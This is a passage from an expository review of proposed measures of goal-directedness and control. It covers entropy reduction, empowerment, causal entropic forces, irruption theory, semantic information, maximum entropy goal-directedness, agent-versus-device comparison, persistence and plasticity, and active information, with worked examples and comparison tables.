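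The only lift that reduces the entropy of its position is the one that always goes to the first floor, which is wrong seven times out of eight. The other two measures do better, but each misses a fault. I(Y;G) is just as high when the buttons are in reverse order, because a passenger who knew the order could still reach any floor. The entropy of the error detects the reversed buttons but not the lift that always stops one floor too high, because a constant error has no entropy. An investigator would also have to check the average size of the error to detect that fault.

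Both measures require the investigator to know G independently of the outcome. If an archer paints the target around the arrow after shooting, the error is always zero. The lift's buttons show its goal before it moves. Without something like a button or a dial, the investigator has to infer the goal from behaviour, which is much harder.

### Matching a demand

Some controllers, such as the centrifugal governor on Watt's steam engines, have to match a demand that keeps changing. Weinberger explains why the engine's speed has to vary with its workload.

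The engine turns a vertical spindle with two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms partly close a valve, which lets in less steam. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. If a mill connects another loom, the engine needs more steam to settle at a steady speed, because the turning force from the steam must balance the heavier workload. The valve lets in more steam only if the arms hang lower, which requires the engine to turn more slowly. A governor that kept the speed exactly constant could therefore never adjust the steam. The slowdown is small. In the simplest version of the equations, speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the workload, so a 10% heavier workload slows the engine by about 5%.

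Suppose the engine is running steadily when its workload changes to one of eight equally likely values. The engine settles at one of eight slightly different speeds, so the entropy of its speed rises from zero to 3 bits if the gauge can distinguish them. The entropy of the steam supply also rises by 3 bits. But the steam always ends up balancing the workload, so the difference between them has zero entropy. Weinberger describes this as matching rather than fixing. The workload serves as G, and the governor has no single target speed. The "desired speed" in the textbook equations is only a modelling convenience.

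Similarly, blood pressure and body temperature change between sleep and waking and during exercise, and insulin can rise before a meal. Weinberger discusses allostasis, the idea that organisms adjust such quantities to the demands they expect instead of returning them to fixed values. A day's blood pressure readings might be widely spread even if the body was regulating blood pressure well.

Measuring the match instead of the speed answers this objection to necessity, but it makes the problem with sufficiency worse. Weinberger also considers a bath with the tap running and the plug out. If someone opens the tap further, the water gets deeper, which increases the pressure at the drain, and the outflow rises until it equals the inflow. With eight equally likely tap settings, the outflow carries 3 bits of information about the inflow, and the difference between them settles at zero. The bath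 does as well as the governor on both measures, although we wouldn't normally say it was trying to match anything.

Both systems also depend on negative feedback, so Weinberger does not think this feedback sets the governor apart. Deeper water drains faster, which stops the water from getting deeper, just as a faster engine receives less steam.

In each case, one quantity can match another only because a third is free to vary. If somebody forced the engine to run at a constant speed, the arms would stop moving and the steam would no longer change with the workload. If a second water supply kept the bath at a constant depth, the outflow would no longer match the flow from the tap. Variation in the engine's speed is therefore part of how the control works, and an investigator would be wrong to take it as evidence against control.

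### Keeping options open

Some researchers associate purpose with having more possible outcomes. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, define empowerment as the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could pass to its own later observations:

empowerment = the maximum of I(A;S) over all ways of choosing A

Here A is a sequence of actions and S is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. An agent has no empowerment if its hundred actions all lead to the same observation, and 1 bit if it can reliably bring about either of two observations. Effective information is similar, but it treats all inputs as equally likely instead of using the probabilities that give the highest result.

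Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent on an infinite square grid. At each step the agent can stay still or move to one of four neighbouring cells, and it can sense its own position. It can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. An immovable box slightly lowers empowerment for an agent near it by blocking some paths. A box that the agent can push and see raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also choose where the box ends up. If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits.

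They propose that an agent with no more specific aim should use empowerment as a general guide and, other things being equal, keep its options open. Following this advice can reduce the entropy of the agent's position, even though keeping options open sounds like the opposite. In a maze of 100 cells, they found that cells with high empowerment tended to be a short distance, on average, from the other cells. If an agent started in a random cell and always went to the cell with the highest empowerment, it would have more options there, and the entropy of its position would fall from about 6.6 bits to zero.

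Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, combine a narrow present with a wide future in a similar way. For each present state of a system, they consider every path the system might take over some period and calculate the entropy of those paths. They then add a force that pushes the system towards present states with more varied futures:

force = T × the gradient of path entropy

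T sets the strength of the force, and the gradient is how steeply path entropy rises as the present state changes. In simulations, the force moved a particle to the middle of a box, where it was farthest from the walls. It also made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and keep it balanced, because an upright pole can easily fall to any other angle. In both cases, increasing the entropy of future paths kept the present position within a narrow range.

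Two further simulations led to much larger claims. In one, a disc too big to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc inside. In the other, two discs pulled a string together to bring an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer compare these results to tool use and social cooperation, and suggest that causal entropic forces might be the basis of a general model of adaptive behaviour. A participant in the online discussion *Causal entropic forces* objects that the labels came after the result. One can run the simulation, see where the discs end up, and then decide to call them a hand, a tool and a piece of food.

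Critics have also questioned the physics. Kappen (2013) argues in *Comment* that in discrete time the force is zero if the noise is the same in every state. A path's entropy is the sum of what each random step adds, so with equal noise everywhere, every starting state has an equally varied future. The science writer Philip Ball (2013) reports that Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis called the physics "made up". Ball found the paper interesting and fairly sober, but thought the video promoting Wissner-Gross's start-up was exaggerated.

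Even if these criticisms are right, the particle and the pole still show that a system can seek varied futures while narrowing its present state. These examples don't show that anything in nature works this way. No force pushes an ordinary particle in a box towards the middle, and an agent that behaved like the simulated one would have to predict its possible futures. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that agents might do this by sampling futures from a learned model of their world.

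### Intention and unpredictability

Irruption theory links purposeful behaviour to greater unpredictability in the body. In *Irruption Theory*, Froese (2023) starts from three axioms: motivations make a difference to bodily processes, nobody can measure how they do so, and bodily processes do not completely determine behaviour. Froese infers that the more motivated an activity is, the less the body's physical state determines it. Froese calls the resulting increase in unpredictability an "irruption", which researchers could estimate from the entropy of brain or muscle signals. In support, Froese cites findings that brain activity has lower entropy in dreamless sleep and higher entropy under psychedelic drugs.

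Froese, Karelin and Ikegami argue in *Making mind matter with irruption theory* that if goals affect behaviour, it must be possible in principle to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from other behaviour by measurement. In their view the autogen fails this test, because chemistry alone explains everything it does. They predict that pursuing a goal makes bodily processes less predictable locally while nudging the organism as a whole towards that goal, though they call the proposal speculative.

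This would not refute the claim that control requires entropy reduction, because the two concern different variables. Suppose a thirsty woman always ends up at the kitchen tap, whichever room she starts in. The entropy of her position falls even if the signals in her muscles become harder to predict. The extra randomness would not get her to the tap. Irruption theory also needs the assumption that the body responds to irruptions in a way that suits the situation, and that response would direct her to the tap.

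An experiment on finger movements found that intention can go with greater variability in what a person is trying to control. Dechaux, Sloan and Kelso (2026), in *On Intention and Fluctuations in the Coordination Dynamics of Animate Movement*, asked ten people to move their index fingers in time with a metronome that sped up from 1 to 3 beats a second. The fingers mirror each other in the easier pattern, called in-phase, and move in parallel in the harder one, called anti-phase. At high speeds, people tend to slip from anti-phase into in-phase. The researchers told participants either to let this switch happen or to keep their starting pattern.

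The main analysis covered only five people. It left out two participants because of poor timing or unclear signals, and three more because they never slipped into the easier pattern, even when told to let the harder one go. When told to hold on to the harder pattern, three of the five kept it and two only delayed the change. The table gives their results when they started in anti-phase, the harder pattern. Relative phase is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle, which is 0 radians for the easier pattern and about 3.14 for the harder one.

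| Metronome speed | Let go: average relative phase (spread), in radians | Hold on: average relative phase (spread), in radians |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.99 (0.57) | 3.26 (0.56) |
| Medium | 0.93 (0.54) | 3.04 (0.54) |
| High | 0.63 (0.60) | 2.33 (0.92) |

At high speeds, outcomes varied more when people tried to hold the harder pattern than when they let it change, so someone who looked only for a narrow range of outcomes would find more sign of control in the trials where people let go. Their effort to hold the pattern shows in how close they stayed to it. On average, they were about 0.8 radians from the harder pattern when they held on and 2.5 when they let go. An investigator has to know the goal to measure this distance.

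Intention itself may not have caused the extra variability. At high speeds, people who let go had mostly slipped into the easier pattern, which is more stable anyway. Intention had no overall effect on the spread, only one that depended on speed, and holding on to the easier pattern made no difference. Everyone did the "let go" trials first, because people in preliminary tests who held on first found it very hard to let go afterwards. Practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

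Dechaux and colleagues used a model to look for the cause. In the model, relative phase moves like a ball in a landscape with a valley for each pattern, and random jolts push the ball about. As the metronome speeds up, the valley for the harder pattern gets shallower and eventually disappears. Holding on deepens it again. When people held on at high speeds, the valley was less steep relative to the strength of the jolts than it had been just before they slipped when letting go. People who held on still kept the pattern, so Dechaux and colleagues conclude that intention both deepened the valley and strengthened the jolts.

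The researchers acknowledge that this conclusion depends on the model. They think intention and fluctuations both arise from the way the body organises itself, and they did not set out to test irruption theory. They also argue that if intention worked by correcting errors, it should have reduced the fluctuations. But overcorrection can make fluctuations larger, as it does in the machine that follows a light.

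### Narrow outcomes that nobody wants

A process can also narrow its outcomes around the wrong value, like the lift that always goes to the first floor. Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, distinguishes how narrow the outcomes are from how desirable they are. Suppose an occupant gives a room 3 points if it ends the day at 20 degrees, 2 points for 19 degrees, and 1 point for 18 or 17. We can convert these scores into a desired probability distribution, q, by making each probability proportional to 2 to the power of the score. The four temperatures then have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

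An efficient code based on q would use 1 bit to describe 20 degrees, 2 bits for 19, and 3 bits for each of the others. Each extra point shortens the description by 1 bit, so getting the highest average score is the same as getting the shortest average description. If p is the actual distribution of outcomes, then

average description length = H(Y) + D(p‖q)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the actual distribution is from the desired one. It is the average of log₂(p/q) over the actual outcomes, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

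| Final temperature | Entropy, in bits | Divergence from the desired distribution, in bits | Average description length, in bits | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 degrees | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Always 17 degrees | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Any of the four, with equal odds | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| The same as the desired distribution | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 2.25 |

A heater that replaced four equally likely temperatures with a constant 17 degrees would remove 2 bits of entropy but increase the divergence by 2.75 bits, leaving the occupant worse off. The table also shows that "desired distribution" is a slightly misleading name, because the occupant does best when the room is always at 20 degrees, not when its temperature follows q. Matching q is best only when the entropy is fixed, for example at 1.75 bits, so that only the divergence can be reduced.

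Wentworth shows that we can always redescribe a problem so that its entropy is fixed. Suppose somebody can settle a question by tossing a coin or rolling a die. If we assume both happen anyway and include both results in the description, the total entropy is the same whichever one they use. Under that description, pursuing a goal never reduces entropy and consists entirely of bringing the actual distribution closer to the desired one.

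The number of bits in each term also depends on how we scale the scores. If the occupant doubled them all, every choice would stay the same, but the divergence for a room that is always at 20 degrees would fall from 1 bit to about 0.46.

Some goals can be achieved while reducing entropy very little. A reader of Wentworth's post imagines a world with 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely states, a quarter of which are bad and the rest equally good. Avoiding all the bad states while leaving the good ones equally likely lowers the entropy only from 100 bits to about 99.58. A large fall in entropy is therefore the wrong sign to look for when someone's only goal is to avoid an accident.

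Wentworth's formula does not cover a dealer who shuffles cards to make every arrangement equally likely. If q gives every arrangement the same probability, every arrangement has the same description length, so shuffling does not change the average length. But the divergence alone does measure the dealer's success. It falls from about 226 bits for a pack in a known order to zero for a perfectly shuffled one, exactly as much as the entropy rises.

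### Having control and controlling

Several of these objections depend on two meanings of "control". Having control means being able to bring about many different outcomes, while controlling means securing one of them. A passenger in the working lift has control over where it goes because there are eight floors to choose from. During a trip to the fifth floor, the lift is controlling its position because it will stop there wherever it began. Klyubin and colleagues make a related distinction between how much an agent could change the world and how much it does.

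The information that the outcome carries about the goal depends on both:

I(Y;G) = H(Y) − H(Y|G)

When passengers' choices vary, the entropy of the floor reached, H(Y), is high if the lift takes them to different floors, and the entropy given their choice, H(Y|G), is low if each choice reliably leads to one floor. A lift that always goes to the first floor produces a reliable outcome, but its passengers have no control over it. A lift that stops at random can reach every floor, but it can't reliably reach any particular one. A thermostat whose dial is stuck at 20 degrees can still control the temperature, but the occupant no longer has control over the temperature. Retargetability, the ability to change the target, is therefore a sign of having control rather than of controlling.

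This distinction answers the objection about changing goals, because entropy should fall for each goal but not necessarily across all of them. It also explains why empowerment and causal entropic forces are compatible with entropy reduction. An agent can secure one position because it can reach many others from there.

It does not help with the case of the thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees through a storm, where every term in the formula is zero. It also does not help with the dealer, whose goal is a wide spread of outcomes.

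The entropy-reduction criterion also excludes people who try and fail, like the patient whose hand swings until the water spills. Two participants in the finger experiment tried to hold the harder pattern but slipped into the easier one. A narrower spread of errors therefore can't be necessary for having a goal, though it might be necessary for successful control when the starting error varies.

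## Tests that add a goal or an intervention to the measurement

Suppose a bird has hidden its winter seeds in one of two trees and has time to search only one of them. If it remembers the right tree, it survives. An investigator could test whether the memory matters by moving the bird to a similar forest where the seeds are equally likely to be in either tree. If the bird then starves half the time, it must have been using what it knew about the first forest to stay alive.

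Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, base a measure on interventions of this kind. They start with the mutual information between a system and its surroundings, and count as semantic information only the part that the system needs in order to go on existing. To find that part, they scramble the correlations. The system and its surroundings each keep the same range of starting states, but chance decides which goes with which. The value of the information is how much worse the system then persists:

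value of information = H(final state after scrambling) − H(final state without scrambling)

They measure persistence by low entropy because a living thing is alive in only a tiny fraction of the arrangements its atoms could form. If its state is spread over a huge number of arrangements, it is unlikely to be in one of those that keep it alive.

Suppose the state of a living bird has an entropy of 10 bits and the state of a dead one 30 bits, with no state in common. Real figures would be far larger. A bird that remembers the tree always lives, so its final entropy is 10 bits. If its memory is scrambled, it is equally likely to live or die. Its final entropy is then 21 bits, which is the average of 10 and 30 plus 1 bit for the uncertainty about whether it lived. The value of the memory is therefore 21 − 10 = 11 bits. If the bird remembered the tree but always flew to the other one, it would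 always die, so its final entropy would be 30 bits and the value of its memory would be 21 − 30 = −9 bits.

If the bird also remembers something that makes no difference, such as which of eight songs a neighbour sang that morning, it has 4 bits of information about its surroundings. To find out how much of this matters, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble as much as they can without changing the final entropy. Here they could scramble the 3 bits about the song, which leaves 1 bit of semantic information.

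One test of the method uses a simulated agent that starts in the middle of a row of five places, one of which contains food. The agent has full information about the food's location, which amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But it can eat anything within one place of itself, so it doesn't need to distinguish the three middle places, and only 1.37 bits are semantic. An agent that goes without food for too long enters a high-entropy state that represents death, and scrambling all the information raises the final entropy by 22.1 bits.

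This measure excludes several cases that are problems for entropy reduction. Rocks moved to other fields crumble no faster than before. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean is much the same an hour later. The ball in the valley has no semantic information either, because the valley is the same in every run and so cannot be correlated with where the ball starts.

### Is staying in existence the right goal?

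The measure also excludes the thermostat. False sensor readings would make the room too hot or too cold but would not damage the thermostat, so the readings contribute almost nothing to its survival. Semantic information is therefore a poor test for control, although it may be a good test for the kind of self-maintenance that Deacon and García-Valdecasas describe.

Even living things sometimes act against their own survival. A honeybee that stings a person usually dies, so its information about the intruder has a negative value if the system is the bee, but may have a positive value if the system is the colony. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundary, the period and the starting probabilities that give the highest scores, which might also make it possible to find agents automatically. They acknowledge that the investigator still decides what counts as persisting, but argue that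 almost any goal requires a system to go on existing, although the stinging bee is an exception.

Low entropy is also an imperfect proxy for staying alive. Suppose an insect follows a scent into tree resin and is preserved in amber for a million years, while insects that missed the resin decay. The scent killed the insect but helped keep it in a low-entropy state. Kolchinsky and Wolpert concede that a system can have low entropy without being viable. One could measure the probability of being alive instead, but that requires listing the states that count as alive, which they say would be extremely hard even for a bacterium.

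An intervention may change more than the investigator intends. A bird moved to an unfamiliar forest might starve because the move frightened it. Tugby, in *The property of goal‐directedness*, points out that it is hard to analyse goal-directedness in terms of what would happen under other conditions without circularity, triviality or counterexamples. Philosophers have met similar difficulties with dispositions such as fragility. A goal-directed animal may fail a test because the test disabled it, just as a fragile glass may survive a fall because somebody packed it well.

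### How well a goal predicts behaviour

A measure that allows goals other than survival needs some way to tell whether a system has them. Dennett's answer is that we may treat something as having beliefs and desires if doing so helps us to predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, make this idea quantitative. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, needs a decision to study and a utility function, which gives each result a score. The calculation has three steps:

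1. List every average score that the decision-maker could achieve, from the worst to the best.
2. For each one, find the policy that achieves it but is otherwise as random as possible. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.
3. Choose whichever of these policies best predicts the actual behaviour, and calculate how much better it does than a guess that treats all actions as equally likely.

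The result is the average, over the actions actually taken, of

log₂ (probability under the best-predicting policy ÷ probability under random choice)

If there are several decisions, one adds up their scores.

In the paper's running example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal odds. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the policy that best predicts its behaviour does too, and the mouse scores 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that chooses at random scores zero. The mouse that always goes to the cheese starts in the middle and ends on either side with equal odds, so the entropy of its position rises by 1 bit, which would count against it in a test that measured only entropy reduction.

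The measure also gives sensible scores for the lift in the eight-storey building, as long as the utility function refers to the passenger's request. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a utility function that ignores instructions can underestimate the goal-directedness of anything that follows them. If the utility is 1 for stopping at the requested floor and 0 for any other floor, the working lift scores log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The lift that always goes to the first floor scores zero, since it reaches the requested floor no more often than a random choice would.

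A system that reliably does the opposite of what the utility function rewards can score as highly as one that does what it rewards. For example, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and they note that one could give such cases a negative sign.

The measure was tested in a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to get from one corner to another without going over a cliff while wind sometimes blows it off course. The agent's score fell towards zero as its choices were made more random. A perfect agent's score also fell when the target area was enlarged, because more policies would have reached it and success was weaker evidence of a goal. But the score stayed high when the test searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, because the agent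 always went to the nearest part of the target and so looked strongly directed towards those few squares.

This search for a goal has to exclude utility functions that reward the actions themselves. Otherwise, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would reveal little to measure how far a language model is directed towards the text it produces. If the investigator leaves out the variable that the system is trying to affect, the score may be misleadingly low. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if a different first move takes them into different surroundings. The measurement also requires trying out other policies in the same environment, which may take too much computation when the environment is complicated.

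Suppose we treat the ball in the valley as deciding at each moment whether to move uphill or downhill. A utility function that rewards being lower predicts every move, so the ball scores the maximum of 1 bit per move. A further problem, then, is that comparing the ball's movement with random choice can show that the movement isn't random without establishing that the ball is making a choice.

### Agents and devices

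Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the hypothesis of a goal with a more demanding rival. They describe a device by the output it gives for each input, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. Each kind of hypothesis gives the observed actions some probability, averaged over all the devices or agents under consideration. If both kinds are equally likely at the outset, then

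probability of an agent = A ÷ (A + D)

where A is the average probability of the actions under the agent hypotheses and D is the average under the device hypotheses.

They tested this with a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices react only to the square in front of them and to their own last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ fixed rules. Each possible agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons, and sometimes makes mistakes.

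| What the triangle does | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 900 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon that is 36 steps away | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns towards another | Agent, if agents can change goals | About 700 trillion to 1 |
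| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The fourth result depends on what the investigator allows agents to do. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, the device description is better. The last result shows that the odds only compare the two hypotheses with each other. Neither predicts random movement well, but the device hypothesis does slightly better.

The result also depends on which goals the test considers. When the triangle followed the walls, the test classified it as a device. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that one might be tempted to say the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but this was not among the four goals the test considered.

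A thermostat gets the highest score on a measure that compares it with random choice, because it switches the heater correctly every time. It is much less clear whether a thermostat is an agent or a device. The device description, "heat when it is too cold", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the room near 20 degrees", and Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, place the thermostat on the border between the two. They classify a falling stone as a device because wanting to reach the ground would not explain the shape of its path. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo falls clearly on the agent side. It only reacts to the position on the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its internal settings.

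But simplicity is difficult to define fairly. If the devices include every possible computer program, some of them will contain a complete planner and a goal. Describing an agent as a device then makes the description longer only by the length of the planner, which limits how strongly the evidence can ever favour the agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. They call the result a subjective probability because it depends on the observer's prior knowledge and biases.

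### Five signs of intentional action

In *The structure of intentional action*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026) try to avoid listing goals. They take five features of intentional action from neuroscience and match each to a quantity calculable from a record of events and actions.

| Feature | Quantity | Expected value when an action is intentional |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Uncertainty about the next action, given what is happening around the agent | Fairly high |
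| Control | How far events made the chosen action less likely | High |
| Memory | Information that past actions carry about the next one | High |
| Endogeny, or coming from within | Information that any single event adds about the next action | Close to zero |
| Complexity | Information that events carry together but not separately | High |

Suppose that a man walking to work carries on past any given point 90% of the time, but only 45% of the time if there is a banknote on the ground. If he sees a banknote and walks on, this counts as log₂(0.9/0.45), or 1 bit, of resistance to distraction, because the banknote made walking on half as likely.

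A staircase light with a switch at each end shows what complexity means. The light is on when exactly one switch is up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, we can't predict the light any better by knowing the position of one switch, but we can predict it perfectly by knowing both. The light would therefore do well on complexity and endogeny even though it has no intentions. Pandžić and colleagues say that none of the five features is sufficient alone for intentional action, which they define as a matter of degree.

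The conflict measure rises with intentional choice. Like irruption theory, this is compatible with the entropy proposal, because the uncertainty is in the actions, not the outcome. But someone who picks each action by rolling a die is also unpredictable, and Pandžić and colleagues expect random agents to score highest on conflict. They also report that earlier researchers found the opposite, with less entropy where there was more intention.

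They have not yet tested the five measures on any agent, and their expectation that random agents will score low on endogeny looks doubtful. If somebody chooses actions by rolling a die, events carry no information about those actions, and the definition treats zero information as a sign that an action came from within. They also admit that they have not solved the problem of where to draw the line between an agent's actions and its environment.

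### Bacteria and a hidden source of heat

Lee and McShea have applied their two measures to real movements. Persistence is how much more often than chance something moves towards a known goal:

persistence = (share of moves towards the goal − R) ÷ (1 − R)

R is the share that would go towards the goal by chance, which may be more or less than half near a wall or on a grid. Plasticity is 1 divided by the increase in path length per extra unit of starting distance. Something that always went straight to the goal would score 1 on both.

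Lee and McShea first used recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* in a channel with a chemical attractant at one end. These bacteria swim straight for a while, then tumble and set off in a random direction. Lee and McShea divided the channel into 11 bands and classified more than 260,000 half-second moves. In most bands, only about 52% of the moves went towards the chemical, which is a persistence of about 0.04. Plasticity was 0.71 for one finishing line and 0.50 for another. Plasticity might have been lower if more bacteria had had time to finish, because Lee and McShea could include only those that reached the line while the camera was following them.

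In the second demonstration, one person moved a finger along the lines of a grid to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate. Each of the 40 trials started at the centre and ended when the finger reached the source. On average, the person first felt the heat about 10 centimetres from the source. Persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48 within that distance and between 0.09 and 0.26 over the next 20 centimetres. Plasticity was only 0.18, because each extra unit of distance added nearly six steps to the search. The grid lowered this score somewhat, since even a perfect searcher would have had to take a longer route to a diagonal source.

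The person succeeded every time, even though the entropy of the finger's position rose, as it did for the mouse. Persistence and plasticity describe this search better, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. Lee and McShea do not conclude that bacteria are more plastic than people, because the two tasks were so different. A fair comparison would require similar tasks, and the investigator would still have to know where the goal was.

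### Active information

Bartlett (2023), in *Causal Capabilities of Teleology and Teleonomy in Life and Evolution*, prefers a measure called active information, which William Dembski and Robert Marks had used to study search algorithms:

active information = log₂ (actual probability of success ÷ probability of success without guidance)

If we treat each move towards the goal as a success, we can calculate it from the same data as persistence.

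| Moves | Expected share towards the goal | Actual share | Persistence | Active information per move, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria near the middle of the channel | 50% | 52.3% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Finger 1 to 2 grid units from the heat | 37.9% | 65.4% | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Finger 8 to 9 grid units from the heat | 45.2% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Something that always moves correctly where chance is almost as good | 99.99% | 100% | 1 | 0.0001 |

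Bartlett uses the case in the last row to criticise persistence, because it gives a perfect score to a system that hardly improved on chance. Persistence measures how much of the possible improvement a system achieved, while active information measures how many times more likely success became. Active information is better for judging whether success needs an explanation.

Bartlett suggests that 10 bits of active information is generally good evidence of purpose if there is an identifiable goal, such as something that benefits an organism. This threshold requires success to be at least 1,024 times as likely as it would be without guidance. Bartlett chose it as a convention, between the 4.3 bits that correspond to a common standard of statistical significance and the 500 bits that some writers think chance could not produce in the history of the universe.

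The test needs to require a goal, because waves could easily pass the 10-bit threshold. Suppose they reliably move 20 large pebbles to one end of a row and 20 small ones to the other. Random arrangement would produce this order about once in 138 billion tries, so the waves contribute 37 bits of active information. This shows that the arrangement was not random, but we would not say that the waves had sorting as a goal.

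The main difficulty is defining "without guidance". As with entropy reduction, a thermostat's score depends on what the investigator compares it with. If the baseline is everything that physics makes likely, it already includes the thermostat, so the active information is zero.

The choice of baseline matters greatly when the subject is evolution. Besides Mayr's teleonomic processes, Bartlett allows for primary teleology, purpose as a basic cause that no mechanism explains, and thinks it was probably necessary to produce the first control systems. Active information alone cannot establish this. If somebody calculates the chance of assembling a useful gene in one random draw and finds that organisms do far better, the result rules out a single random draw. It is not evidence against natural selection, which keeps useful changes and builds on them over many generations. Arguing for a further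 cause would require estimating how likely the gene was under a baseline that already included selection.

### What each test requires

All of these tests depend on choices by the investigator as well as on behaviour. Even the five signs of intention, which do not require a goal, require the investigator to separate actions from the environment.

| Test | Goal | Baseline | Intervention | Access to internal states |
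|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic information | Continued existence, as the investigator defines it | The same system with its correlations scrambled | Yes, in reality or in a model | Yes, enough to estimate the entropy of the system |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | A utility function, or a set of them to search | Random choice | Yes, the investigator must be able to try other policies | No |
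| Agent and device comparison | A list of possible goals | A set of possible devices | No, but it needs a model of the environment | No |
| Five signs of intentional action | None | None, but it needs probabilities for events and actions | No, though tests with distractions would help | No |
| Persistence and plasticity | A known target | Random movement for persistence, a direct path for plasticity | No, but plasticity needs varied starting distances | No |
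| Active information | A set of outcomes that count as success | The chance of success without guidance | No, unless the baseline has to come from an experiment | No |
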